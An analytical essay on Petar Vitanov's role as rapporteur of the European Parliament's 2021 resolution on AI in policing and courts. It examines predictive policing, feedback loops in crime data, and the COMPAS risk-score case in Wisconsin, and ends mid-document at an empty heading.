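# Petar Vitanov on predictive policing and algorithmic bias in criminal justice

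## What Vitanov said, and his part in the 2021 resolution

Petar Vitanov is a Bulgarian Socialist politician who sat in the European Parliament elected in 2019 with its main centre-left group, the Socialists and Democrats (S&D). On 6 October 2021 Parliament adopted a resolution on artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by police and courts. Vitanov was its rapporteur, the member who steers a report through committee, negotiates the wording with the other political groups and presents the result to the full Parliament. In that role he spoke against AI systems that predict who will commit crimes, arguing that they discriminate against minorities and the poor and undermine the right to be presumed innocent. *5 Reports of Petar VITANOV*, a page on Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records, also lists his work on a readmission agreement with Belarus and a law on infrastructure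 for alternative fuels.

The resolution has no legal force and did not require the police to change anything. It began as an own-initiative report, which Parliament uses to state a position without making law. It could still influence the regulation that became the AI Act. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had proposed that regulation in April 2021, and Parliament was just beginning its own work on it.

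Predictive policing means using data analysis to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. The civil liberties organisation Statewatch, in *New technology, old injustice*, separates two types. Place-based forecasting ranks locations and times so that commanders can decide which streets to patrol. Person-based prediction ranks or flags individuals as likely offenders or likely victims. Risk-assessment tools are used later, once a person is in the court system. They score the person's chance of reoffending or of missing a court date, and judges or parole boards consult the score when deciding on detention, sentence or release. Flagging and scoring people are both forms of profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

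The presumption of innocence is the right of anyone charged with an offence to be treated as innocent until proved guilty according to law. Much of Vitanov's case depends on whether this right also protects someone the police have flagged but not charged.

### From Ciuhodaru's draft to the vote

Tudor Ciuhodaru, a Romanian member of Vitanov's group, wrote the first draft. He was rapporteur in mid-2020, according to *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees*, an article in the EU criminal law journal eucrim. Ciuhodaru saw great opportunities for the police in AI, but also serious risks to liberty. He asked for explainable algorithms, compulsory audits, final decisions made by humans, and a moratorium on facial recognition. Judging by the amendments that followed, his draft mentioned predictive policing only in a list of technologies that police use. Vitanov had taken over as rapporteur by June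 2021.

Members of the European Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (the civil liberties committee) tabled 204 amendments to the draft. Parltrack's *Activities of Petar VITANOV related to 2020/2016(INI)* lists 18 of them under Vitanov's name, all dated 20 July 2020. Unlike his later speeches, none of these amendments mentions predictive policing, bias or the presumption of innocence.

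In the sharpest of the eighteen amendments, Vitanov wrote that people trust AI tools too much because the tools seem "objective and scientific", and that officials lack the confidence and knowledge to override an algorithm's recommendations. In another he proposed that police forces should buy only tools whose algorithms and logic they can audit, which would exclude products that vendors keep closed as proprietary. Ciuhodaru had already called for a compulsory assessment of the effect on fundamental rights before any deployment; Vitanov added that it could often build on the data protection assessments that EU law already requires. He also noted how hard it is to locate responsibility for harm when so many people and components contribute to a system. In one amendment, plainly favourable to the technology, he wrote that AI "has the potential to be a permanent part of our criminal justice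 ecosystem".

All eighteen of Vitanov's amendments also appear in Parltrack's list of Ciuhodaru's 24, so they look like joint work. In one of the six he signed without Vitanov, Ciuhodaru demanded that the parties to a case have access to the data behind assessments of dangerousness and reoffending, which is closer to Vitanov's later theme than anything in the shared eighteen. Vitanov was not the one who raised crime prediction in 2020, but he may still have had an opinion on it, since colleagues in one group divide up the work and may leave the harder demands to others.

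Several other members proposed wording on the use of AI in policing and the courts. Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch liberal, is the most likely source of the clause against behavioural prediction. In amendment 180, one of 23 that Parltrack lists for her, she opposed police use of AI "to make behavioural predictions for individuals or groups" on the basis of past behaviour or group membership. Cornelia Ernst, of the Left group, went further in amendment 191, also recorded by Parltrack, and called for a ban on such predictions where they significantly affect people, whatever characteristics they draw on. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate who sat with the Greens, wrote the passage about New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, where police departments had told a visiting delegation that they had given up their programmes. Parltrack also records that Breyer proposed a ban on AI in judicial decisions.

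Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch Christian Democrat in the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Parliament's largest group, supplied the resolution's warning that predictive policing finds patterns and correlations but "cannot answer the question of causality", and so cannot be the sole basis for an intervention. In the same amendment, number 190 and one of 39 that Parltrack lists for him, he acknowledged that predictive policing can help police work more effectively and proactively.

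The negotiators merged all this into one paragraph of the European Parliament's compromise text of 24 June 2021. They kept Lenaers's warning but dropped his concession. They chose in 't Veld's verb, "opposes", over Ernst's "ban", and added historical data, location and "any other such characteristics" to her list of grounds. On the courts they did write "ban", but only for AI that proposes judicial decisions, whereas Breyer wanted to rule out any AI assistance to judges. The negotiators called for outright bans elsewhere in the same document, so the softer verb for predictive policing was probably deliberate.

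Some of the wording that Vitanov shared with Ciuhodaru also survived. The negotiators kept the passage on over-trust and added "discriminatory" to its list of ways a result can be wrong. They also kept the demand for auditable tools, and added courts and independent auditors to those who should have access. The phrase "permanent part" remains too, but it is now a reason to take fundamental rights seriously. Vitanov therefore wrote parts of the resolution and oversaw the rest, and on prediction he was defending sentences that other people had written. The resolution is poor evidence of how he himself would have argued that point, though this does not make him insincere.

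The committee adopted the report on 29 June 2021 by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions (Paulic, *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities*). Before the plenary vote, the EPP tabled three amendments, to the moratorium on facial recognition, the ban on biometric mass surveillance and the paragraph on predictive policing. Parltrack records a separate roll call on each. Civil society groups told Computer Weekly that the changes would enable discriminatory predictive policing and mass biometric surveillance. Members rejected the amendments on 5 October, and the resolution passed by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. According to Rogal (2021), in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*, the S&D, the liberals of Renew Europe and the Greens voted for it without exception, and all but seven EPP members voted against.

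### The speeches of 4 October 2021

Vitanov's recorded comments on the subject come mainly from two short speeches in one evening's debate and two press statements. He states conclusions more often than he argues for them, so the reader has to infer some of his reasoning.

Vitanov opened the debate by calling AI a method and a tool that lawmakers must tie to the goal of improving people's well-being (European Parliament, *Verbatim report of proceedings*, 2021). He said the technology held great promise if developed and used ethically, but that some uses violated fundamental rights. For those uses he wanted "clear red lines", including the possibility of prohibition in future legislation.

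Vitanov said there was no longer any question that AI can discriminate, including on grounds of race: "We actually know for sure that this is the case." He cited data from several non-governmental organisations, the committee's visit to the United States in 2020 and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. He spoke of people who had lost social security benefits because of faulty tools, and of people whom police had arrested because of flawed facial recognition. He said the victims are always "the poor, the immigrants, the coloured or the Eastern Europeans". He did not exempt democracies, because in his view a flawed technology is flawed no matter who uses it.

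The evidence he named relates only loosely to crime prediction tools. A large part of the speech was about facial recognition, and his one specific citation, the American Civil Liberties Union's testimony to the US Congress in May 2019, concerned error rates in matching faces. The lost benefits concerned welfare administration. On crime prediction, he referred only in general terms to organisations' data and to the American visit.

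In *MEPs approve report opposing predictive AI*, Fair Trials, a criminal justice campaign group, presents Vitanov's remarks as drawing on its own report, *Automating Injustice*. That report documented people, including children, whom police watched, stopped, questioned or arrested because of algorithmic assessments. Fair Trials had called for a ban a month before the debate. Its cases are good evidence that such harm happens, but they don't show how often it happens or whether officers without the software would have treated the same people better.

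Vitanov discussed prediction in three sentences near the end of the speech. He said that predictive, profiling, risk-assessment and automated decision systems target individuals and "profile them as criminals", with serious consequences for them before they have done what the system profiles them for. He said he had always thought this could happen only in the movies. His list includes systems used at different stages of criminal justice, and the presumption of innocence applies very differently across them, since a person sentenced with the help of a risk score has already been convicted, while a person on a police list may never be charged.

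The third of those sentences exists in two versions. In the official record Vitanov says that "the very purpose of the systems is to undermine" the right to be presumed innocent. Fair Trials prints it as "the very purpose of the systems undermines" that right. In the first version, he accuses the people who build and buy these systems of intending to undermine the right, and he offered no evidence of that intention. In the second, the systems may sincerely be meant to find offenders early and still conflict with the right. The official record is verbatim and so more likely to be accurate, but the milder version is the argument worth testing.

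Rogal's press account contains another such slip. It links Vitanov's remark about the movies to the list of victims, but in the record he made the remark about prediction.

Vitanov ended the opening speech by ranking rights above both new technology and security, on the ground that nobody is secure without freedom. This argument is incomplete, since it is also plausible that people who live in fear of violence are not very free. His opponents emphasized this point in the following hour.

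In his closing speech, Vitanov said that everyone in the room agreed on the benefits of AI in law enforcement and the importance of rights, and that the remaining disagreement was a political choice. According to the record, he then said, "I urge you not to reject all of the amendments tabled". He cannot have meant this, because the reason he gave was that the amendments would significantly alter the spirit of the report, and he went on to attack the position behind them. Either he misspoke or the transcript has a stray "not".

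Vitanov challenged members who favoured the other side to convince a single mother that her children are potential criminals, when she works twelve hours a day and lives in a poor neighbourhood because she can't afford anything better. He told them to try the same with the poor, immigrants and foreigners, who would be suspects "only because the AI says so". He asked whether members would be able to sleep at night, and said that he could not.

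The example is rhetorical, but it contains an argument. The children have done nothing wrong, and their mother did not really choose where they live, so a system that counts their location against them makes poverty a ground for suspicion. The negotiators had added location to in 't Veld's list that June, and it is the ground in the final clause that best fits the example.

The two press statements are shorter and add little reasoning. After the committee vote, Vitanov described predictive policing and biometric mass surveillance as science fiction that had become "a reality in some countries", and welcomed the committee's recognition of their "inherent danger" for democracy, as quoted in Counter Terror Business' *AI safeguards needed against mass surveillance*. He was more combative after the plenary vote. In the S&D Group's *S&Ds on artificial intelligence*, he accused the EPP and the far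 right of trying to create loopholes around citizens' rights. He said fundamental rights are unconditional, with "no ifs, no maybes", and added, "We are clear in opposing predictive policing based on the use of AI".

### Bans or safeguards

Speakers in the debate of 4 October disagreed over whether to ban certain police uses of AI or allow them under conditions, but none argued that the police should be free to use AI as they liked.

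Ylva Johansson, the EU commissioner for home affairs, supported police use of AI, subject to conditions. "It's simply not true that we have to choose", she said of security and rights. She began with the murder of the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries that summer, when police caught the suspects within the hour using a smart camera system and a fragment of the getaway car's number plate. In one German state, she said, investigators of child sexual abuse had seized 3,000 terabytes of data in a year, which would take a single officer more than 2,000 years to view. She said that data protection law, court rulings and parliamentary oversight already provided safeguards, and that the Commission's proposed regulation would add more by classing profiling systems used to detect or investigate crime as high-risk and setting strict requirements for them.

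Her examples make a good case that AI can help the police, which Vitanov had not denied. Reading number plates, sorting seized images and searching the messages of drug gangs are ways of investigating crimes that people have committed or are already planning. None of them involves predicting from someone's history or neighbourhood that the person will offend. The examples would be reasons not to ban police AI in general, but the resolution contains no such ban.

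The EPP's speakers addressed the issue more directly. Tom Vandenkendelaere, from Belgium, thought it "too easy to argue for moratoria or bans" without considering what officers face in their work. He argued that Parliament should stop singling out particular tools and instead judge each use in its context: whether it is necessary and proportionate, how limited it is in time and place, who oversees it, and whether someone must authorise it beforehand. Lenaers added that AI could help the EU's 1.5 million police officers, including by forecasting criminal activity, and that a ban would deny police a technology criminals would still have.

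Vitanov replied that attaching conditions to a bad tool does not fix it. He said his own camp protects rights by keeping unreliable applications out of use, while the other camp proposes conditions for the use of "the same unreliable applications". The argument can be taken further than he took it. Johansson had assured members that experts must confirm each potential match before the police act. That works for a face, because an expert can compare two photographs. An officer who receives a forecast about someone has no comparable fact to check, because the crime has not happened. Vitanov could also have used his own amendment of July 2020 in the debate. If officials tend to trust a machine's output and hesitate to override it, the human check that nearly every speaker for safeguards relied on is weaker than it sounds.

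The word "unreliable" is a weak spot in his reply, because it leaves him open to the response that engineers should improve the tools. Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal whose group voted for the resolution, said more or less that. He wanted investment in the technology until it was good enough, and wanted it used to reduce the discrimination already present in policing. Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak conservative, asked for honest comparisons between human and algorithmic decisions, and said the authorities should then adopt whichever does better. This was perhaps the best challenge of the evening, because everything Vitanov had said about error and prejudice could also be true of police officers and judges, but he did not address it.

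Other supporters of the report argued that greater accuracy would not be enough. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, maintained that neither human oversight nor error-free data would make such decisions compatible with constitutional guarantees, and the Danish liberal Karen Melchior said it was not only a question of getting the technology good enough. Vitanov leaned the same way in his opening speech, since even a perfectly accurate system would single people out before they had done anything. When he answered his critics, though, he argued that the technology was unreliable, an objection that better software could in principle overcome.

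## Police forecasting in New York and Cambridge, and the argument about bias

Paragraph 24 of the resolution, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), sets out the case against crime prediction. The negotiators began with Lenaers's warning that correlations are not causes. They said that predictive systems cannot reliably predict what an individual will do, and concluded that a prediction cannot be the "sole basis for an intervention". They then pointed to American cities that had given up such systems, including New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose police had turned to community policing and seen crime fall. Parliament therefore opposes police use of AI to predict the behaviour of individuals or groups in order to identify "people likely to commit a crime".

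The point about causality is weaker than it looks. A barometer predicts storms without causing them, and a commander who wants to know where burglars will strike next week doesn't need a theory of burglary. Causes matter once the police act on the forecast, because someone then has to know whether a patrol will prevent any crime. Causes also matter if a correlation exists only because officers looked harder in one place than in another, since the software is then forecasting police activity rather than crime.

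The "sole basis" rule also fits badly with the ending. An officer with a prediction and one other reason, however weak, would satisfy the rule, but Parliament goes on to oppose making the prediction at all. The two positions came from different members' amendments, and nobody reconciled them.

Paragraph 24 uses the word "opposes" rather than "ban", and it contains no request to the Commission or the member states. The wording still had some political meaning. According to Computer Weekly's *MEPs approve report opposing certain uses of AI by police*, the EPP's rejected alternative would have let police use these systems with "the utmost caution" once safeguards against bias were in place.

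The last few words leave a bigger gap, because Parliament opposes attempts to identify people. A prediction may not draw on location, but a system that ranks street corners for patrols identifies nobody, so place-based forecasting arguably falls outside the text. The residents of a street could be called a "group", though that stretches the text. Legislators can cover places explicitly. The definition that Pittsburgh adopted in 2020, which the legal scholar Emily Silverman quotes, includes "the locations or frequency of crime".

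### What New York and Cambridge had given up

The New York Police Department (NYPD) forecast where crime was likely to happen. The evidence comes from a lawsuit by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, which requested the department's records in June 2016 and sued when the department refused. According to the Brennan Center's *NYPD Predictive Policing Timeline* (2021), the department had used its own algorithms since 2013 to help decide where to send officers. Before that, it relied on hot-spot maps, some of which staff still made by hand.

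In the spring of 2016 the NYPD also tried out software from three companies, PredPol, Azavea and Keystats. For each precinct, shift and type of crime, each company had to name five boxes, 300 feet on each side, where it expected offences. PredPol complained that the department's fixed grid made it issue predictions for boxes where crime was practically impossible. The department refused to change the grid so that it could judge all the vendors equally, and PredPol withdrew in May. After the trial ended in June, the NYPD chose to develop its own algorithm, as the Brennan Center (2021) learned from the documents.

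The NYPD continued its in-house forecasting after the vendor trial. In 2017 the forecasts covered six types of crime, including shootings, burglaries and robberies, according to the Brennan Center's *Freedom of Information Law Request* (2018), and The Intercept (2018) still described the algorithm as current in January of that year. The NYPD may have phased it out in the two years before the members' visit, but these documents record only the end of the vendor trial. An officer talking about that trial could truthfully have told visitors that the department had tested predictive policing products and dropped them.

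Later disclosures don't settle the matter. In Vital City's *How To Deploy AI To Improve Policing in New York*, a former NYPD director of analytics reports that the department's official position, as of March 2025, was that it had permanently adopted no new AI system since Patternizr. Patternizr, in use since December 2016, searches past robberies, burglaries and thefts for ones that the same people may have committed. Some lawyers call this predictive policing and a police department might well not, so whether predictive policing was "phased out" depends partly on how it is defined. New York now requires city agencies to disclose their algorithmic tools, and the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) counts three at the NYPD for 2025. These annual reports start with 2022, too late to show what the department was using when the members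 visited.

The resolution lists a report of the February 2020 mission among its references, but its only support for the claim is that members "were informed" by the two departments. Agence Europe's *Delegation of MEPs to Washington and Boston to discuss data protection* (2020) gives an itinerary that does not include New York. Perhaps NYPD officers travelled to meet the delegation or spoke to it remotely. Either way, Parliament presented hearsay from a briefing as a finding.

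The claim also expanded during drafting. In his original amendment, which Parltrack reproduces, Breyer wrote that New York and Cambridge had dropped their programmes only because of "a lack of effectiveness". He used "discriminatory impact and practical failure" to describe what audits had found in Chicago and Los Angeles, in programmes that tried to predict how individuals would behave. The adopted text lists all three as reasons why New York and Cambridge dropped their programmes. So the statement that those two police forces had found their own systems discriminatory is probably an editing accident. The negotiators also cut Breyer's remark that Los Angeles and other cities had shut down place-based systems, the only passage that would have shown that Parliament had such systems in mind.

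The NYPD may have believed that its forecasts were accurate but still showed a "lack of effectiveness". In slides released through the lawsuit, it reported sizeable improvements in the share of offences that fell inside its predicted boxes, which is a measure of accuracy. But an accurate forecast can still be useless if officers ignore it or would have gone to the same places anyway.

Cambridge is harder to check. Its best-known crime algorithm is Series Finder, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built with the city's police in the early 2010s. Like Patternizr, it helps detectives investigate past crimes by looking for burglaries with the same culprit. If Cambridge's police had this programme in mind, it has little to do with the conclusion of paragraph 24. City departments must report publicly on their surveillance technology every year. The City of Cambridge's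 *Annual Surveillance Reports* (2020) went to the council on 28 February, in the week of the visit, but Parliament did not cite them.

Parliament notes that the switch to community policing "has led to a decline in crime rates". It bases this causal claim on a sequence of events, yet in the same sentence it faults software for being unable to tell correlation from cause. In the plenary debate, the Dutch Green Kim Van Sparrentak put the claim more strongly, with Boston in place of Cambridge. She said that replacing predictive policing with community policing had lowered crime in New York and Boston (European Parliament).

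Crime in New York had been falling since the early 1990s, in years with and without algorithms. Murders there rose by more than 40 per cent in 2020. The pandemic makes that year unrepresentative, but in June 2021 the negotiators were still writing that crime was declining.

Research on community policing doesn't lend much support either. There are decent reasons to prefer community policing, but it hasn't been proven to reduce crime. Gill, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2014) systematically reviewed 25 reports and found that it improved people's satisfaction with the police but had limited effects on crime. In November 2021 Blair, Weinstein, Christia and colleagues published coordinated field experiments in six countries of the Global South and found no reduction in crime.

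### How a false difference sustains itself

Parliament makes its argument about bias independently of New York, in three other paragraphs of the resolution that differ in how strong a claim they make. In paragraph 8 it says that bias can come from historical data, developers' choices and the way systems are used, and that it tends to grow. In paragraph 22 it says more specifically that the data behind predictive policing reflects "ongoing surveillance priorities" and so "may end up" amplifying existing bias. In paragraph 23 it says without qualification that records of racist policing "will inevitably lead to racist bias" in the software's output.

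Members had heard the argument a few days before they flew to America. Andrea Nill Sánchez, who directed the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, told a committee hearing that predictive policing would "never be safe" until the underlying criminal justice system was reformed (The Next Web's *AI Now* (2020)). She relied on the institute's study of "dirty data", meaning records produced by corrupt or unlawful policing. Techdirt's *EU Parliament Told Predictive Policing Software Relies On Dirty Data* quotes her testimony that such data had gone straight into Chicago's system and that there was an extremely high risk of this in New Orleans. The New Orleans claim is about a risk, so it does not show that the problem is inevitable.

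Paragraph 22 describes a feedback loop in which predictions direct police attention, and that attention produces the records the software uses to make its next predictions. A numerical example shows when this loop does harm. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past policing recorded 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. The police have 100 patrols, and each patrol finds 0.5 offences in either district.

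If commanders split the patrols 60/40, in line with the records, officers find 30 new offences in the first district and 20 in the second, which brings the totals to 90 and 60. The first district still accounts for 60 per cent of recorded crime, and further rounds split the same way would not change that. The original error in the shares gets no worse, but each round of new data seems to confirm it.

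If commanders instead send every patrol to the district that ranks highest, officers find 50 offences there and none in the other. The totals become 110 and 40, so the top district's share is 73 per cent, and it rises to 80 per cent after another round. The initial records and the underlying crime are the same as before, but the gap now grows because of the rule for using the ranking.

The example leaves out people who call the police. If residents of each district also report 50 offences per round, wherever the patrols are, the first district's share under the 60/40 split drops to 56 per cent after one round and drifts towards the true figure of half. When all patrols go to the first district, its share settles at about two thirds, so the reports limit the error but don't remove it.

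The strength of the feedback loop depends heavily on the type of crime. Police learn of drug possession mostly by searching for it, and of burglary mostly from victims' reports. The six crime types in New York's system were largely ones that victims report, so the loop is a weaker objection there than Parliament's general wording implies. It still applies in part, because people who distrust the police report less, and officers influence which assaults are recorded as felonies. The design of the 2016 trial also limited the loop. Every precinct got its own five boxes, so the vendors' forecasts could concentrate patrols within a precinct but could not move them from one precinct to another.

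Other inputs carry a different risk. Azavea asked the NYPD for the locations of methadone clinics, pawn shops, mental health facilities and laundries, among other things. Extra patrols do not increase the number of these places, so the data does not add to the feedback loop. But it correlates with poverty, and a forecast built on it comes close to the problem in Vitanov's example of the single mother who cannot afford a better neighbourhood.

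### Simulations and field trials

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared the result with an estimate of actual drug use from a national health survey. Drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police records, and therefore the simulated patrols, were concentrated in poorer, largely non-white districts. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. The study clearly demonstrates the first step of the feedback loop, for the type of crime most exposed to it. PredPol replied that it did not use its software to forecast drug crime.

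In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler, Neville and colleagues (2018) showed mathematically that if the data include only crimes that patrols discover, all the patrols eventually end up in one of two districts, even when the real difference between them is slight. Crime reports from residents weaken the effect but do not cancel it, as in the arithmetic above.

Unlike those two studies, a randomised trial in Los Angeles observed officers at work. Officers received patrol maps from either the algorithm behind PredPol or a human crime analyst, with the source chosen at random each day. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference between the two conditions in the share of arrests by ethnic group. There were more arrests inside the algorithm's boxes, but there was also more crime, and the arrest rate was no higher once they adjusted for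 that.

This trial is the best evidence against the strong version of Parliament's claim, and the closest thing to the honest comparison of humans and algorithms that Jurzyca asked for in the debate. But the analysts worked from the same department's records as the algorithm, so both sets of maps could share a bias and the trial would still show no difference. It also compared individual days, whereas the feedback loop takes months or years to build up. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, which is a reason to want a replication but not to dismiss a randomised trial.

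The findings on accuracy are just as mixed. Mohler and colleagues (2015) reported from trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, that the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as analysts did, and that patrols following it reduced crime by 7.4 per cent on average. Sankin and Mattu (2023), journalists at The Markup, checked 23,631 predictions that the same company's software had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime that was later reported. The low hit rate is partly due to each prediction covering a small area and a short shift, so the figure would be more informative alongside an analyst's hit rate for the same streets. Still, a prediction that is wrong more than 99 times in 100 is a weak reason to treat people in the area as suspects.

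### Whether software can be racist

The facial recognition and welfare cases behind Vitanov's claim of racial bias do not carry over easily to crime forecasting. When software matches a face to the wrong person, someone can establish the person's identity and count the errors for each ethnic group. Forecasts of crime in a district are harder to check, because what officials know about that crime comes largely from the same records suspected of bias. To support his claim about forecasting, Vitanov needed the feedback loop or the Oakland simulation, but he mentioned neither.

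Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian conservative who had drafted the legal affairs committee's opinion, asked whether anyone really supposed that artificial intelligence was a racist and a misogynist. He was attacking paragraph 9, on identification technology, but the question also applies to forecasting. Artificial intelligence is neither, and the argument about bias doesn't require it to be. The two-district example involves only counts and a rule for sending out patrols, yet the residents of one district still get more police than their conduct warrants. If those residents mostly belong to one ethnic group, the result is discriminatory regardless of intent.

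Javier Zarzalejos, of the Spanish centre-right, made a better point. He said he had the impression that, in the cases his colleagues raised from other cities and countries, the racist biases were not in the algorithms. Much of paragraph 23 supports this view, since Parliament traces the bias there to police conduct and asks for national plans against racism in policing. Scrapping the software would therefore leave the bias in place, because a sergeant with a hand-drawn map of the same 60 and 40 offences would make the same mistake. But the algorithm can also add to the bias, depending on which rule people choose for it. Identical records led to a stable 60 per cent under one rule and to 73 per cent and rising under another.

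For the same reason, one of Parliament's remedies looks weak. In paragraph 22, it recommends that the teams who build and buy these systems reflect the diversity of society. Keystats made the same argument to the NYPD in 2015, when it offered its racially diverse staff as a complement to Azavea's "homogeneous workforce". A more diverse team would still start from the same crime files, though it might ask better questions about them.

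Tudorache hoped that AI could reduce the bias already present in policing, and the arithmetic partly supports this. In the first example, dividing the new offences by the patrols that found them gives 0.5 in both cases (30/60 and 20/40), so the false difference disappears. Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction based on this principle, which gives a discovery less weight the more heavily police had been patrolling the place. A department can write down such a rule, test it and apply it every night, which it cannot do with a sergeant's hunches.

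The correction needs a record of where officers spent their time. In its slides, the NYPD described a simpler method that scores each box by its past offences, weighted by how many days ago they happened. It listed as future work measuring how long officers spent in the highlighted areas, using vehicle locations and eventually officers' phones. The correction also fails if no patrol ever visits the second district, because there is nothing to divide. And it assumes that an hour of patrol means the same thing everywhere. If officers search people in one district for things they overlook in the other, offences per patrol will differ too, and the corrected map will be wrong in the same direction as the uncorrected one.

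## Risk scores in criminal courts, and the argument about opacity

Unlike the New York forecasts, which concerned streets, a risk score concerns one named defendant, and a judge may read it just before deciding whether that person goes to jail. In recital N of the resolution, the European Parliament notes that courts in several countries use AI to support decisions on pre-trial detention, sentencing and probation. It says, without giving evidence, that this "has led to" worse prospects for people of colour and other minorities. It also acknowledges that courts in the EU, apart from some member states, use such tools mainly in civil cases. Evidence of harm therefore has to come from elsewhere, chiefly the United States.

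"Has led to" is a strong claim. To support it, someone would have to show that minority defendants do worse when judges see a score than when they decide without one.

### Parliament's demands and Vitanov's amendments

In paragraph 16, Parliament insists that a human make every decision with legal effect, and calls for a ban on AI "for proposing judicial decisions". In paragraph 10, it says that suspects struggle to get meaningful information about how these tools work, and therefore to challenge the results in court. Paragraph 14 would give the parties to a criminal case access to the data collection process and the resulting assessments. Under paragraph 17, police and courts could buy only tools that outsiders can audit, and vendors could not keep them closed as proprietary.

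The word "proposing" makes the ban hard to apply. It covers software that converts a risk score into recommended release conditions, but not a score alone, such as eight out of ten, because the judge still has to decide what follows from it. Breyer's wording, a ban on AI for "the assistance of" judicial decisions, would have covered both. According to Parltrack, he submitted it three times. In one version for the legal affairs committee, the ban would last only while fundamental rights and human review were not fully guaranteed. His version for the civil liberties committee had no such limit.

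Vitanov did not ask for this ban in any of his eighteen amendments. His contribution on the courts was about trust and access. In amendment 149, which Parltrack reproduces, he presented over-trust as an established fact. The negotiators turned this into a warning in paragraph 15 about what may happen "when individuals overly trust" a tool. They also changed his remark that officials lack confidence into a call to build confidence, and added a sentence by Breyer before Vitanov's text, saying that people who rely only on a machine's output cannot make an independent assessment. Vitanov's original is more interesting because researchers can check whether judges defer to scores.

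In amendment 164 he asked that the police buy only tools that are open "to at least the police forces themselves". This would have let police forces inspect their own software, but it would have given defendants no direct access. Breyer had wanted the tools released as open-source software, which any defence lawyer could have read, but paragraph 17 only recommends this "where possible". The European Parliament (2021) added courts and auditors to the list of those who must have access in its compromise text. The list still leaves out defendants, although Parliament does want results to be intelligible to them.

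### A secret score in Wisconsin

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) shows how much that omission matters. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS rates a person's risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending on scales from one to ten, and Loomis scored high risk on all three.

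The same report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nevertheless told Loomis that COMPAS had rated him a high risk to the community. In ruling out probation, he cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". The sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

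Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs each factor. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The justices ruled against him 7–0 (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016). They reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge, could check its 21 questions and answers, such as the entry for twelve previous arrests, and could argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

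So Loomis could check the program's inputs but not how it used them. He believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state replied that it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. Nobody in the courtroom could establish who was right, yet the justices held that the use of gender "promotes accuracy". The defence's expert witness also said that a sentencing judge could not tell whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

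Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court had refused it over her objection.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court did set limits. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely outside prison. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the tool's method is secret, that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minorities, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

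The justices said that a score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison, but they also allowed judges to consult it when diverting low-risk offenders from prison to an alternative. These two positions are hard to reconcile. Suppose two offenders are both bound for prison and differ only in their scores. If the judge diverts the one with the low score and imprisons the other, the second offender's score has determined whether he goes to prison.

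Openness probably would not have changed Loomis's sentence. The trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged it if nobody had mentioned the score. But the judge was defending his own decision, so his account of what influenced it may be unreliable.

### Whether an audit helps a defendant

Anastasopoulou (2025), in *Exploring algorithmic governance*, distinguishes between opacity that comes from the complexity of machine learning and opacity that a company creates by claiming a trade secret. Loomis's complaint was about trade secrecy, which a government can avoid by refusing to buy the product. Refusing might deprive courts of the best tools, though in this case the loss would probably have been small. Abrahamson cites a study in which a model using four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest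 and number of earlier arrests) predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did.

An independent audit would have answered some of the questions in Wisconsin. Auditors could have tested the scores on local offenders, measured the errors for each ethnic group and settled the argument about gender. If they had published the results, any defence lawyer could have used them. Few defendants can afford their own expert, so a published audit may be worth more to them than a right to read source code.

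But a defendant needs to know about his own score, and an audit evaluates the tool in general. Wexler's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner whom the parole board turned down despite an excellent record. He found a mistake in one of the answers used to calculate his COMPAS score, but he couldn't show how much it had affected the score because the weights were secret. He needed someone to correct the answer and recalculate the score, and an audit showing that the tool was accurate on average would not have helped him.

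Paragraph 14 does not clearly provide for that. Loomis already had the assessment and the answers behind it, so access to "the data collection process and the related assessments" might have given him little more. Parliament also left open whether a defendant's right to examine witnesses should extend to the source code, or to the person who wrote or operated the program, a question raised in the University of Luxembourg's *AI in law enforcement and criminal justice contexts* (2025). A simpler rule would let the defence change any disputed answer and see the new score. The vendor could keep its code secret and the defendant could still show whether an error affected the score, though enough such requests might reveal the weights.

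### Why two measures of fairness conflict

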